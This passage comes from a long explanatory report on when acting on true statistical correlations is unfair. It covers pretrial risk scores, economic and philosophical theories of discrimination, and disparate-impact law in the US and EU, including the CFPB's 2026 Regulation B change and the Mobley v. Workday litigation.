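There was no sign that the Virginia scores widened the racial gap in sentences across the state, but the gap grew in the courts that seemed to rely on the scores most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more often lenient to White defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

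### Recommendations, reforms and automatic release

Evidence from Kentucky suggests that a recommendation can affect judges' decisions separately from the risk score. Judges there already had risk scores before June 2011, when the state began to recommend release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Albright compared these cases with high-risk ones, for which the advice had not changed. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent. Some of the increase came from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to consider them. After accounting for this, Albright attributes a 30 to 40 percent rise in lenient decisions near the cut-off to the recommendation itself.

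Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a score. Albright's explanation is that judges fear blame if someone they release commits a crime, and a recommendation lets them share the blame. Albright also found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same score.

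The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points after the policy began, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Megan Stevenson, whose study produced these figures, told the site that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Stevenson and Doleac (2018) use Kentucky as a case study of how much a risk score's effect depends on how judges use it.

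New Jersey had more success, but how much the score contributed is unclear. On January 1, 2017, the state replaced a system that relied heavily on money bail with one based on defendants' risks, as measured by the PSA. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) examined the results. Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains* reports that the number of people who spent ten or more days in jail fell by a third. It also notes that Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA, paid for the evaluation. Cindy Redcross, one of the evaluators, described the changes as an "ambitious package of reforms" that included nearly abolishing money bail. That change could have shortened many jail stays even without a score.

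Kentucky also tried automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without a judge's decision. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that the program cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while new arrests rose by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how many hours in jail are justified to prevent one missed court date, and reminders might prevent some missed dates without jailing anyone.

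## When it is wrong to act on a true correlation

Economists have two standard explanations for why an employer might treat equally good applicants from two groups differently. Gary Becker proposed in 1957 that the employer may dislike one of the groups and demand more of its members. The other is statistical discrimination, in which the employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be and so relies partly on the average for the applicant's group. Edmund Phelps described this in 1972 for groups whose averages differ. Kenneth Arrow added in 1973 that employers' expectations can create the difference, for instance if workers who expect rejection see no point in training.

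*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) examines a third possibility, that employers rely on group averages but have them wrong. It reviews 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten economics journals. Of these, 49 tested whether discrimination came from dislike or from statistical reasoning, but only seven tested whether the beliefs behind it were accurate.

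### Why decisions do not reveal the motive

Suppose an employer gives applicants a test that measures their productivity with some random error. Because the test is imperfect, the employer combines the score with the average it expects for the applicant's group:

estimate = (τμ + ηs)/(τ + η).

Here *s* is the test score and μ is the expected group average. The weight τ is larger when members of the group differ little from each other, and η is larger when the test is precise. The employer hires anyone whose estimate reaches *u*, so the lowest score that gets an applicant hired is

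*s* = ((τ + η)/η)*u* − (τ/η)μ.

With τ = 0.5 and η = 2, the required score is 1.25*u* − 0.25μ. If the employer expects an average of 5 in group M and requires an estimate of 6, applicants from group M need a score of 6.25. If a researcher then finds that applicants from group F need 6.75, three different kinds of employer would produce that result.

| Employer | Average it expects in group F | Estimate it requires from group F | Lowest score it accepts |
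|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes group F | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |
| Thinks group F is less productive | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Both | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.75 |

Data on performance help only a little. Suppose the true average in group F is 4.5. An employer that knew this and did not dislike the group would accept scores from about 6.4, so the researcher can rule out that this employer both knows the average and has no dislike of the group. A researcher who assumes that employers know the true average will conclude that this one dislikes group F, but it may only be mistaken about the average.

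Bohren and colleagues showed this mistake in an experiment. They had 577 people act as employers and offer wages to workers who had taken a 50-question maths test. The employers saw profiles with details such as age, sex and country, but no scores. On average they offered Indians 32.9 cents and Americans 30.7 cents, although the Americans had done about as well on the test. Mistaken beliefs about the scores could explain this gap without any prejudice against Americans. When asked to guess the scores, the employers expected Indians to score 2.7 points higher, which was more than enough to explain the offers. After the employers learned the true averages, the gap in their new offers fell by half.

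The same information made things worse for women. Men had scored 3.3 points higher on average, but the employers had guessed a difference of only 1.9 points and had offered women about 1 cent less than men. Once the employers knew the true averages, that 1-cent gap grew by 0.6 to 1 cent, depending on the method of calculation.

A well-validated model is like an employer who has correct information and no dislike of any group. Good data can correct mistaken beliefs about group averages, but statistical discrimination based on accurate averages may remain, and more testing cannot show whether that is morally wrong.

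### Disadvantages that come from past injustice

A woman whose partner has abused her is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, even if she has left him. A life insurer that charges by risk will therefore charge her more. Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that the insurer has a moral reason not to, because the higher price would add a financial harm to the original wrong. This reason applies even though the correlation is true and the insurer had no part in the abuse.

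According to Hellman, a decision compounds an injustice if the decision-maker takes the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and the victim ends up worse off. If a state unfairly underfunds a school and an employer later rejects a former pupil for lacking skills, the employer compounds the injustice. More accurate data would not help, because the former pupil does lack the skills. Hellman contrasts this with arrest records from unfair policing, where better data would correct at least some of the error.

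Other reasons can outweigh this one. Hellman does not think, for example, that anyone must stay with an abusive partner because that partner was once abused. In hiring and lending, Hellman accepts that the principle may help only people who fall slightly short of the usual standard.

If an insurer charges victims of abuse the same as everyone else, its other customers pay more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 20 are victims of abuse, and expects to pay out $600 a year for each victim and $200 for each of the others. Covering these payouts with a single price would mean charging everyone $208, only $8 more than the others would pay if victims were charged separately. But a competitor that charges victims $600 could offer everyone else $200 and take most of the insurer's customers. Hellman therefore thinks a law may be necessary, and cites a count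 of 42 US states that ban at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

A lender faces a harder problem, because it can see that an applicant has a low income but not whether discrimination caused it. Hellman says the lender should go by the best evidence it has, and that its reason to avoid compounding an injustice is weaker when the evidence of that injustice is weaker. A model that uses other features instead of income can still compound the injustice, because discrimination that lowered a man's pay may also have damaged his credit history, his health and his chances of marrying.

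In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) locates the moral problem in a decision's future effects, not in the history of the person it affects. When race correlates with income or education, people use race to guess at both, and those who expect to be judged this way have less reason to invest in skills. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks mean that one person's setbacks also harm others in the group, and stigma reduces the public's sympathy. Accurately choosing the best candidates can sustain this pattern of inequality. Eidelson's objection would apply even to an employer that could predict everyone's performance perfectly, if the people it chose were disproportionately white and male.

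The two accounts sometimes support different decisions. Hellman's gives an insurer a reason to protect an abuse victim who belongs to no disadvantaged group, but Eidelson's gives it little reason. Eidelson's applies more easily to a Black applicant from a privileged family, whose rejection would add to a racial pattern without clearly compounding any earlier wrong to them. Eidelson's account is also easier for a developer to use, because group results are usually easier to find than the causes of one person's disadvantage.

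### Judging people by what others did

Another complaint is that using a score means judging people by the behaviour of strangers. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) cites a version from the writer Cathy O'Neil, who says that these systems lead us to ask how "people like you" have behaved when it would be better to ask how you have behaved.

Taken literally, the objection that people should not be judged by what others did would rule out almost every prediction. A borrower's own missed payments are a sign of future default only because other people who missed payments often went on to default. A loan officer who relies on experience is generalizing from other borrowers too.

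The complaint is stronger when a feature records what somebody else did. Hellman gives the example of a prisoner seeking parole whose father and brother are both in prison. If crime in the family predicts reoffending, a parole board could improve its forecasts by counting his relatives' crimes against him. Using the default rate at a borrower's college raises a similar problem, which a lender can reduce by looking at the borrower's own degree and income.

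Better information about the person may not solve the problem, though. Wang and colleagues cite research that compared full models with models based only on circumstances people could not control. In many areas, the full models were hardly more accurate. A person who gets a bad score from such a model probably could not have done much to avoid it.

### Effects on racial hierarchy

Kassam and Marino argue that using an algorithm is racially discriminatory if it harms marginalized people in ways that add to racial stratification, even if the algorithm's predictions are accurate. For example, if racism holds back Black employees at a company, a model may correctly predict that Black applicants will get fewer promotions there. If the company rejects them for this reason, it will prolong the inequality.

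Weighing the harm of needless detention against the harm of a new offence can justify different standards for different groups. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that wrongful detention does more damage in Black communities, and that courts should therefore require a higher risk before detaining Black suspects. The detention threshold is *D*/(*D* + *R*), where *D* is the harm of needless detention and *R* is the harm of a new offence. If a court considers the two equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If needless detention does one and a half times as much harm in one group, the threshold for that group rises to 60 percent.

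Hellman objects that benefiting some members of a group cannot make up for treating others unfairly. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness between individuals may not be the central value in opposing racism. That reply will not satisfy a defendant if a court detains him at 55 percent risk but releases someone from another group with the same risk.

The approach also requires forecasting what a tool will do to society, which may be harder than forecasting an individual's behaviour. In the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, more members of disadvantaged groups got loans under machine learning, but the differences in interest rates widened. It is not obvious whether that would strengthen or weaken the racial hierarchy.

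### When the goal is the problem

In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) imagines a company that uses an algorithm to promote the employees predicted to add most to profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will have to care for elderly relatives, which could make them less available outside regular hours. An economist finds no bias, since the system maximizes profits as intended. Kasy also imagines a university that admits minority applicants with lower predicted grades, and an auditor who calls its system biased. Both experts define bias as a departure from a goal, without asking whether the goal is good.

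A common test for discrimination compares the average productivity of the people an employer hired from each group. If those from one group are more productive, the employer has probably held that group to a higher standard and could make more money by hiring more of its members. The test can therefore detect prejudice that costs an employer money, but not a profitable practice that makes inequality worse.

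Kasy would start from the welfare of the people affected and give extra weight to the worse off. Suppose a firm is choosing between two candidates for a job that pays $50,000. The first would bring the firm $53,000 and could earn $48,000 elsewhere. The second would bring the firm $52,000 and would otherwise live on $15,000. Hiring the second candidate costs the firm $1,000 but raises the candidates' combined income by $33,000. The firm could reasonably ask why it should bear that cost, and anyone using Kasy's approach would have to answer that as well as estimate the benefits.

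Kasy says that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests in this way. That is true of the productivity test but less true of the demand for equal false positive rates, which a profit-maximizing lender with accurate scores will often violate.

Allstate's pricing plan for Maryland shows how a company can use a plausible correlation for an objectionable goal. In 2013 the insurer told state regulators that, according to a new risk model, most of its car insurance prices were out of date. It proposed adjusting the new prices with a second model that accounted for how customers would react, instead of moving everyone to them at once, and said it wanted to limit cancellations. Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory. When The Markup and Consumer Reports analysed the filing in 2020, they found that some customers who already paid the most would have faced increases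 of up to 20 percent, while people whom Allstate had been overcharging would have received only small discounts.

People who already pay high premiums may well be less likely to shop around. If so, a more accurate model would only help an insurer find the customers it can most safely overcharge. Suppose two drivers each cost an insurer $1,000 a year in claims, but one would leave after a 5 percent price increase and the other would accept 20 percent. Charging the second driver more is profitable, so it is not biased under the definition of bias Kasy criticizes. The life insurer in Hellman's example at least charges more for a higher risk, but this driver would pay more only for being unlikely to leave.

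### Arbitrary rules used by everyone

A chance correlation gives an employer no such advantage. Suppose an employer rejects every programmer who has not visited a particular manga site, based on a pattern that arose by pure luck. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that such arbitrariness is not a moral problem except in special circumstances. The employer harms its own interests by turning away good programmers. An applicant who complains about this is in effect claiming that the employer owes it to applicants to pursue its own interests competently, and it is hard to see why it would. An employer that breaks a promise about its criteria, or rejects people because of their race, does wrong for other reasons.

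The moral problem arises when many employers use the same rule. Suppose ten employers each reject 30 percent of good applicants. If their rules are arbitrary and unrelated, only about 6 in a million good applicants will be rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same software, all ten will reject the same 300,000. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes now all affect the same people.

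Creel and Hellman think that shutting people out on this scale requires a justification. An employer can defend a valid score by saying that it helps find good workers, but an arbitrary rule has no such benefit. An audit that compares groups could miss the problem, because the software might reject 30 percent of every group. They propose making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness.

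How often this happens in hiring is uncertain. More than a third of the hundred largest American companies have used HireVue, but Wang and colleagues say HireVue trains its models on each client's existing employees, so two clients may reject different people. Tools from different vendors could still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data.

### Seven objections to predictive decisions

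Wang and colleagues combine several of these concerns in a case against what they call predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. They raise seven objections. The table's last column, added for this report, shows whether each objection mainly concerns the correlation or how an organization uses it.

| Objection | Example | Main concern |
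|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A student who is likely to leave college because of a move to another city will benefit little from extra help | Use |
| The recorded outcome differs from the intended one | A hiring model may learn who is a good tutor from students' ratings, which are often biased | Correlation |
| The people or conditions differ from those in the data | Courts across the United States use a score based on a small sample of defendants in Ohio | Correlation |
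| Life outcomes are hard to predict | Some people commit crimes on the spur of the moment | Correlation |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | A calibrated score gives unequal false positive rates when base rates differ | Use |
| People cannot effectively challenge a decision | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data | Use |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Borrowers open store credit cards to improve their credit scores | Both, because use weakens the correlation |

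Three of the seven objections mainly concern the correlation, and they apply when it is weak, unstable or related to the wrong outcome. None of the seven is specifically about chance correlations.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages to find real systems. These included the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from a machine-learning conference, and descriptions of Kaggle competitions with large prizes. They found 47 possible examples and chose eight that were still in use, well documented and especially consequential. The eight include COMPAS, HireVue, the Allegheny child-welfare tool and a loan model from Upstart.

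Wang and colleagues then looked for evidence that each objection applied to each system. They report concrete evidence for 22 of the 56 combinations and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other 34. COMPAS has concrete evidence for six of the seven objections, whereas a life insurance model called Velogica has only partial evidence for all of them. They attribute the gaps largely to secrecy and a lack of research. That is plausible, but the case against some of the systems is still mostly an argument by analogy. Because the eight systems were chosen for their importance, they also cannot show how common the problems are among predictive systems in general.

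Wang and colleagues say that developers cannot easily avoid the objections by redesigning a system. One of their eight cases, the health-cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, partly contradicts this, because training it on a different outcome removed most of the measured racial bias. Some of the other objections are harder to fix. For example, a new outcome would not give people a way to challenge a decision.

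They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise, and they offer 27 questions that a developer should have to answer. They would demand more from a government than from a private firm, and more from a court that detains people than from a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday. They would demand less where people have a choice. Job applicants usually have one because different employers use different criteria, but applicants lose much of that choice if the employers all use the same software.

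### The costs of refusing to predict

Refusing to use a true correlation can hurt the people the refusal is meant to protect. In the phone-battery example, 12.5 percent of all applicants default. A lender that accepts only default risks below 12 percent and knows nothing else about the applicants will refuse everyone. If it may consider whether their phones are charged, it will lend to the 60 percent who have charged phones, since only 10 percent of them default. If these applicants are poor and have no credit history, banning the feature would prevent them from getting loans.

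The usual alternative to a model is a person, who also makes predictions. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein defend algorithms partly by comparing them with human decision-makers. According to Eidelson, they argue that algorithms can protect people against human biases and that investigators may be able to examine an algorithm in ways they cannot examine a human decision. The research on bail judges also suggests that replacing a score with human judgement can lead to more mistakes.

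The psychologist Michael Inzlicht makes a similar case in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*. He points out that people game human decisions too, and mentions a friend with perfect vision who wore fake glasses to a job interview. His best example is the health-cost score, because researchers found its bias and largely removed it, which was easier than retraining thousands of doctors would be.

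A secret model may in principle be easier to inspect than a judge's mind, but that is little help to a defendant who cannot see it. Obermeyer and colleagues could study the score because they had a hospital's data, including the scores and the patients' health records. Wang and colleagues found that none of the eight systems they examined seemed to give people an adequate way to challenge a decision, and they note that defendants could not correct false information about themselves in COMPAS.

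Inzlicht also suggests using AI to decide asylum claims, since Canada received more than 260,000 claims in 2023 and takes about four years to decide them. The delay does harm, but a faster system would need to predict who would face persecution if Canada sent them home. Governments rarely learn what happens to people after deportation, so a model would probably learn from officials' past decisions instead.

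Another alternative is a lottery. Inzlicht objects that drawing names from a hat would be a terrible way to decide who gets parole. Wang and colleagues propose choosing at random only among people who meet a minimum standard, and say this may not suit bail. It could work better in hiring, where scores are often so weak that an employer would lose little by ignoring them. An applicant whom the software underrates would also still have a chance at the next firm.

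## How the law separates validity from use

Until 1965, the electricity company Duke Power openly kept Black workers at a North Carolina plant in the lowest-paid department. On the day the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, the company added two aptitude tests to the high-school diploma it already required for the better departments. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. Duke Power had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted good work, and employees who had met neither requirement were doing well in the better departments.

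In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees without finding that the company had meant to exclude them. It held that the law also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can justify them. This is the doctrine of disparate impact. The Court added to it in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), and Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991. A case now has three steps, which *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* describes:

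1. The applicant points to a specific neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by offering an alternative that meets the employer's needs without the significant effect, if the employer has refused to adopt it.

Suppose a warehouse hires only people who live within ten miles, and its applicants propose a questionnaire about shifts and transport instead.

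| Rule | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Hires who stay a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives within ten miles | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Passes the questionnaire | 55% | 50% | 70% |

Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a pass rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of an unequal effect. The distance rule's ratio is two thirds. The warehouse then proves that people who live nearby stay longer, which is relevant to the job. But the questionnaire keeps just as many workers, and its pass-rate ratio is 0.91. The second step tests whether the correlation is real and relevant. The third tests whether the employer needs to use it this way, so the warehouse can lose at that step even if nobody disputes the correlation.

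### Whether a correlation is enough

Albemarle, a paper company, had tried to justify its tests by comparing employees' scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Supreme Court objected that nobody could tell what the supervisors had been ranking, so the recorded outcome was doubtful. The study also covered the wrong population. The Court noted that it examined experienced White workers, while the company gave the tests to applicants who were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not White.

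The 1978 federal guidelines also addressed the data mining problem that Smith later raised. The agencies generally accepted a correlation that was significant at the 5 percent level, but they warned employers against trying many tests and relying on the few that worked, because chance inflates the apparent validity of tests chosen this way. They named large samples and cross-validation as safeguards.

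None of this helps much against an accurate model. Barocas and Selbst worried in 2016 that such a model would pass the second step almost automatically. If it predicts a job-related outcome well, the employer can point to its accuracy, even if that accuracy comes from past inequality.

The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that a statistical correlation alone should not be enough to justify an employer's use of a model. An employer using a traditional test starts with a reason to think a skill matters, then checks whether the test predicts performance. Data-mining software picks features because they correlate with the outcome, so confirming the correlation afterwards proves little. Kim would require the employer to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and that errors or bias in the data have not distorted it.

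Fresh data can answer the circularity objection when a correlation is due to chance, but not when the outcome itself is biased, as with the managers' ratings of disabled employees. A court that followed Kim would ask where the ratings came from. But if "substantively meaningful" required an explanation for every feature, employers might have to give up biographical questionnaires, which predict performance better than cognitive ability tests, while commuting distance would pass easily because a long commute is an obvious reason to quit. Kim's standard would catch many bad models, but the third step matters more for the good ones, which also worried Barocas and Selbst.

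### Many models with the same accuracy

An applicant who wanted to use the third step against a paper test had to find an alternative test. Software makes alternatives much easier to produce. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Two models that each misjudge about 10 percent of applicants can disagree about as many as 20 percent of them if they misjudge different people.

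Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 400 in each group would repay. Each of the lender's two models rejects all 200 applicants who would default and 100 who would repay.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused in group A | 90 | 50 |
| Good borrowers refused in group B | 10 | 50 |
| Approval rate in group A | 62% | 70% |
| Approval rate in group B | 78% | 70% |
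| Share of all applicants judged correctly | 90% | 90% |

The lender earns the same from either model. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer Model 2 and may never find out that it exists.

Emily Black and colleagues, including Barocas and Kim, argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that firms should therefore have a legal duty to search for equally good models with smaller disparities before they use a model. Their main argument is that if such an alternative is available, the larger disparity isn't necessary for the business. They would put the duty on the firm because it has the data and already tries many versions of a model during development, while a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the model.

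A search can remove only the avoidable part of an approval gap. In the example, both groups repay equally often, but if their default rates differed, an accurate model would usually still approve fewer people from the riskier group. A small gap found in a search may also be due to chance. If a lender builds 200 models that all have a true approval gap of 6 points and tests each on 1,000 applicants per group, the one with the smallest measured gap could show almost none, so the lender should check its choice on fresh records.

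It is harder to decide how much accuracy a firm must give up. Upstart, the online lender, agreed in 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model. The monitor identified a possible alternative with a smaller racial gap in approvals. In its final report in 2024, however, it described an impasse over whether Upstart should adopt the alternative, because they disagreed about how to treat a possible loss of accuracy.

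Choosing a model for its racial results may itself be discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing that few minority candidates had scored high enough to be promoted. Defenders of this practice reply that a developer comparing unfinished models, unlike New Haven, takes nothing away from anyone who has already passed. The difference is real, but a court might not find it decisive.

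### The change in federal policy

In April 2025, President Trump made a broader version of that objection in Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that disparate-impact liability all but forces businesses to consider race and stops employers from using genuine tests of skill. He told all federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, including under the employment statute, and to review pending cases that relied on it. He also asked the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides similar state laws.

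An employer with a valid test can rebut the presumption of discrimination by showing that the test is job-related. The order leaves out this second step when it describes the doctrine as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. Still, proving validity in court is expensive, and some employers may drop a good test to avoid the risk.

Job applicants can still bring these cases themselves because a president cannot repeal a statute, but they can no longer expect much federal help. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported the applicant in the lawsuit against the software company Workday, for example. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the agency relied on guidance about hiring algorithms that was later deleted.

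The change went further in credit. From 1977 the federal regulation on credit discrimination included an "effects test" based on *Griggs*. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), that ended the test from July 21. The bureau had already stopped using it. That spring it told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, but the bureau adopted it unchanged.

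NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by a consumer advocacy group, quotes the old and new wording. Under the old wording, a lender whose neutral practice disadvantaged a protected group more than others needed a legitimate business reason that it could not reasonably achieve as well by less unequal means. The new wording prohibits a neutral feature only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic.

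The CFPB's new rule removed the test of validity along with the test of use. In the earlier example of zip codes, half of the feature's apparent effect on default came from leaving out race. A credit card company that used those zip codes only to predict default would comply with the rule. In principle, a company that used a feature with no predictive power would also comply, as long as it did not intend the racial effect, although a court might take the use of such a feature as evidence of intent.

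### What remains in credit and housing

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued the CFPB on May 27, 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, test models for discrimination. The plaintiffs argue in their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026), that the rule contradicts fifty years of authority from Congress, regulators and courts.

The central dispute is whether the wording of the credit statute, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, allows disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, relying partly on that act's language about the consequences of an action. The CFPB says the credit statute does not provide for them. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the statute on *Griggs* and said so in its reports. Consumer Finance Monitor's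 *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists credit cards, car loans and personal loans among the kinds of credit most affected by the answer.

The plaintiffs did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule during the case, so it is in force. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides will file written arguments until January 12, 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Court may well adopt the CFPB's view. In the meantime, a borrower could sue and ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the statute.

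The rule does not affect claims about mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation in January 2026, but a repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. That decision also limits these claims by requiring the plaintiff to identify a policy that caused the statistical disparity.

State laws also remain in force. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong credit discrimination laws. State officials can bring cases themselves, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. In May 2026 Maryland amended its housing law to protect against policies with a discriminatory effect. For hiring, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination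 claims. A national lender or employer may therefore have to justify a model in one state but not in another.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The court in the leading American case on hiring software has not yet addressed validity. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Other applicants later joined and added claims about sex. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley notify other people over 40 so that they could join the age claim.

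Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, as HR Dive notes. In support, the company pointed to an amendment expressly covering applicants that Congress had considered but not passed, according to HRExaminer's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. In July, Lin refused to allow an immediate appeal because an appeal would not bring the case closer to an end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

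Between those two decisions, on June 22, Lin ruled that applicants could also use California's discrimination law, even if they lived elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs allege Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. If it does, it can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

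Lin also let proceed a claim that the software screens people out using signs of illness. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives employment gaps as an example. Such gaps could easily both really predict something employers care about and act as a proxy for disability, so the second and third steps would matter if the claim went that far.

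On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim and to reject wider classes that could include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's side of the dispute. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data do not include it. Finally, it says applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

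More than three years after Mobley sued, the parties are still arguing about issues in the first step. If the case goes further, the plaintiffs will have to proceed without Workday's own bias tests, because a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, the privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously and that they consider only qualifications.

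### Checking disparity without validity

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish an independent audit before they use certain hiring software. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 30 percent of White applicants and 21 percent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7.

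The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no evidence that the scores predict good work. In effect, the audit covers only the first of the three steps, and random scores would do well on it. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it could not have settled two of the main claims against Workday.

Few employers seem to comply. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have been covered, since the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found only one problem.

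### What *Loomis* allowed

The three steps do not apply to a judge's sentence. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that an unequal effect does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection unless the government intended it. Eric Loomis therefore relied mainly on the right to due process when he challenged the use of COMPAS in Wisconsin. He had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high risk scores before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the secret formula, that the scores were based on how a group had behaved, and that they took his sex into account.

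The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 2016. It accepted the use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates, so including it made the score more accurate. But it limited how judges could use the score. They may consider it when deciding whether a low-risk offender can safely stay out of prison, or what conditions of supervision to impose. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons for the sentence.

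The court also required that judges receive written warnings with the scores, including that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that no study had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. So the court allowed limited use of the scores before anyone had shown that they were valid there. The limits are hard to enforce, because a judge who has seen a high score may not know how much it affected the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the sentencing judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

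### The European Union

European law also covers neutral rules with unequal effects, as "indirect discrimination." The organization using such a rule must show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. "Appropriate" roughly matches the second step of the American test, and "necessary" the third.

The EU's Court of Justice has added a further test. A Bulgarian electricity company put its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where it said tampering was common, and at normal height elsewhere. In the 2015 *CHEZ* judgment, the Court told the Bulgarian judges that even if they found nothing else would work as well, they still had to decide whether the harm to the residents, including the stigma, was out of proportion to the company's aim. A company can therefore lose even if it is right about the correlation and has no equally good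 alternative.

EU law can also forbid the use of an accurate statistic outright. Insurers could once charge men and women different prices if reliable data supported the difference. The Court of Justice struck down that exception in 2011. The Wisconsin court, by contrast, accepted the use of sex in COMPAS because it improved accuracy.

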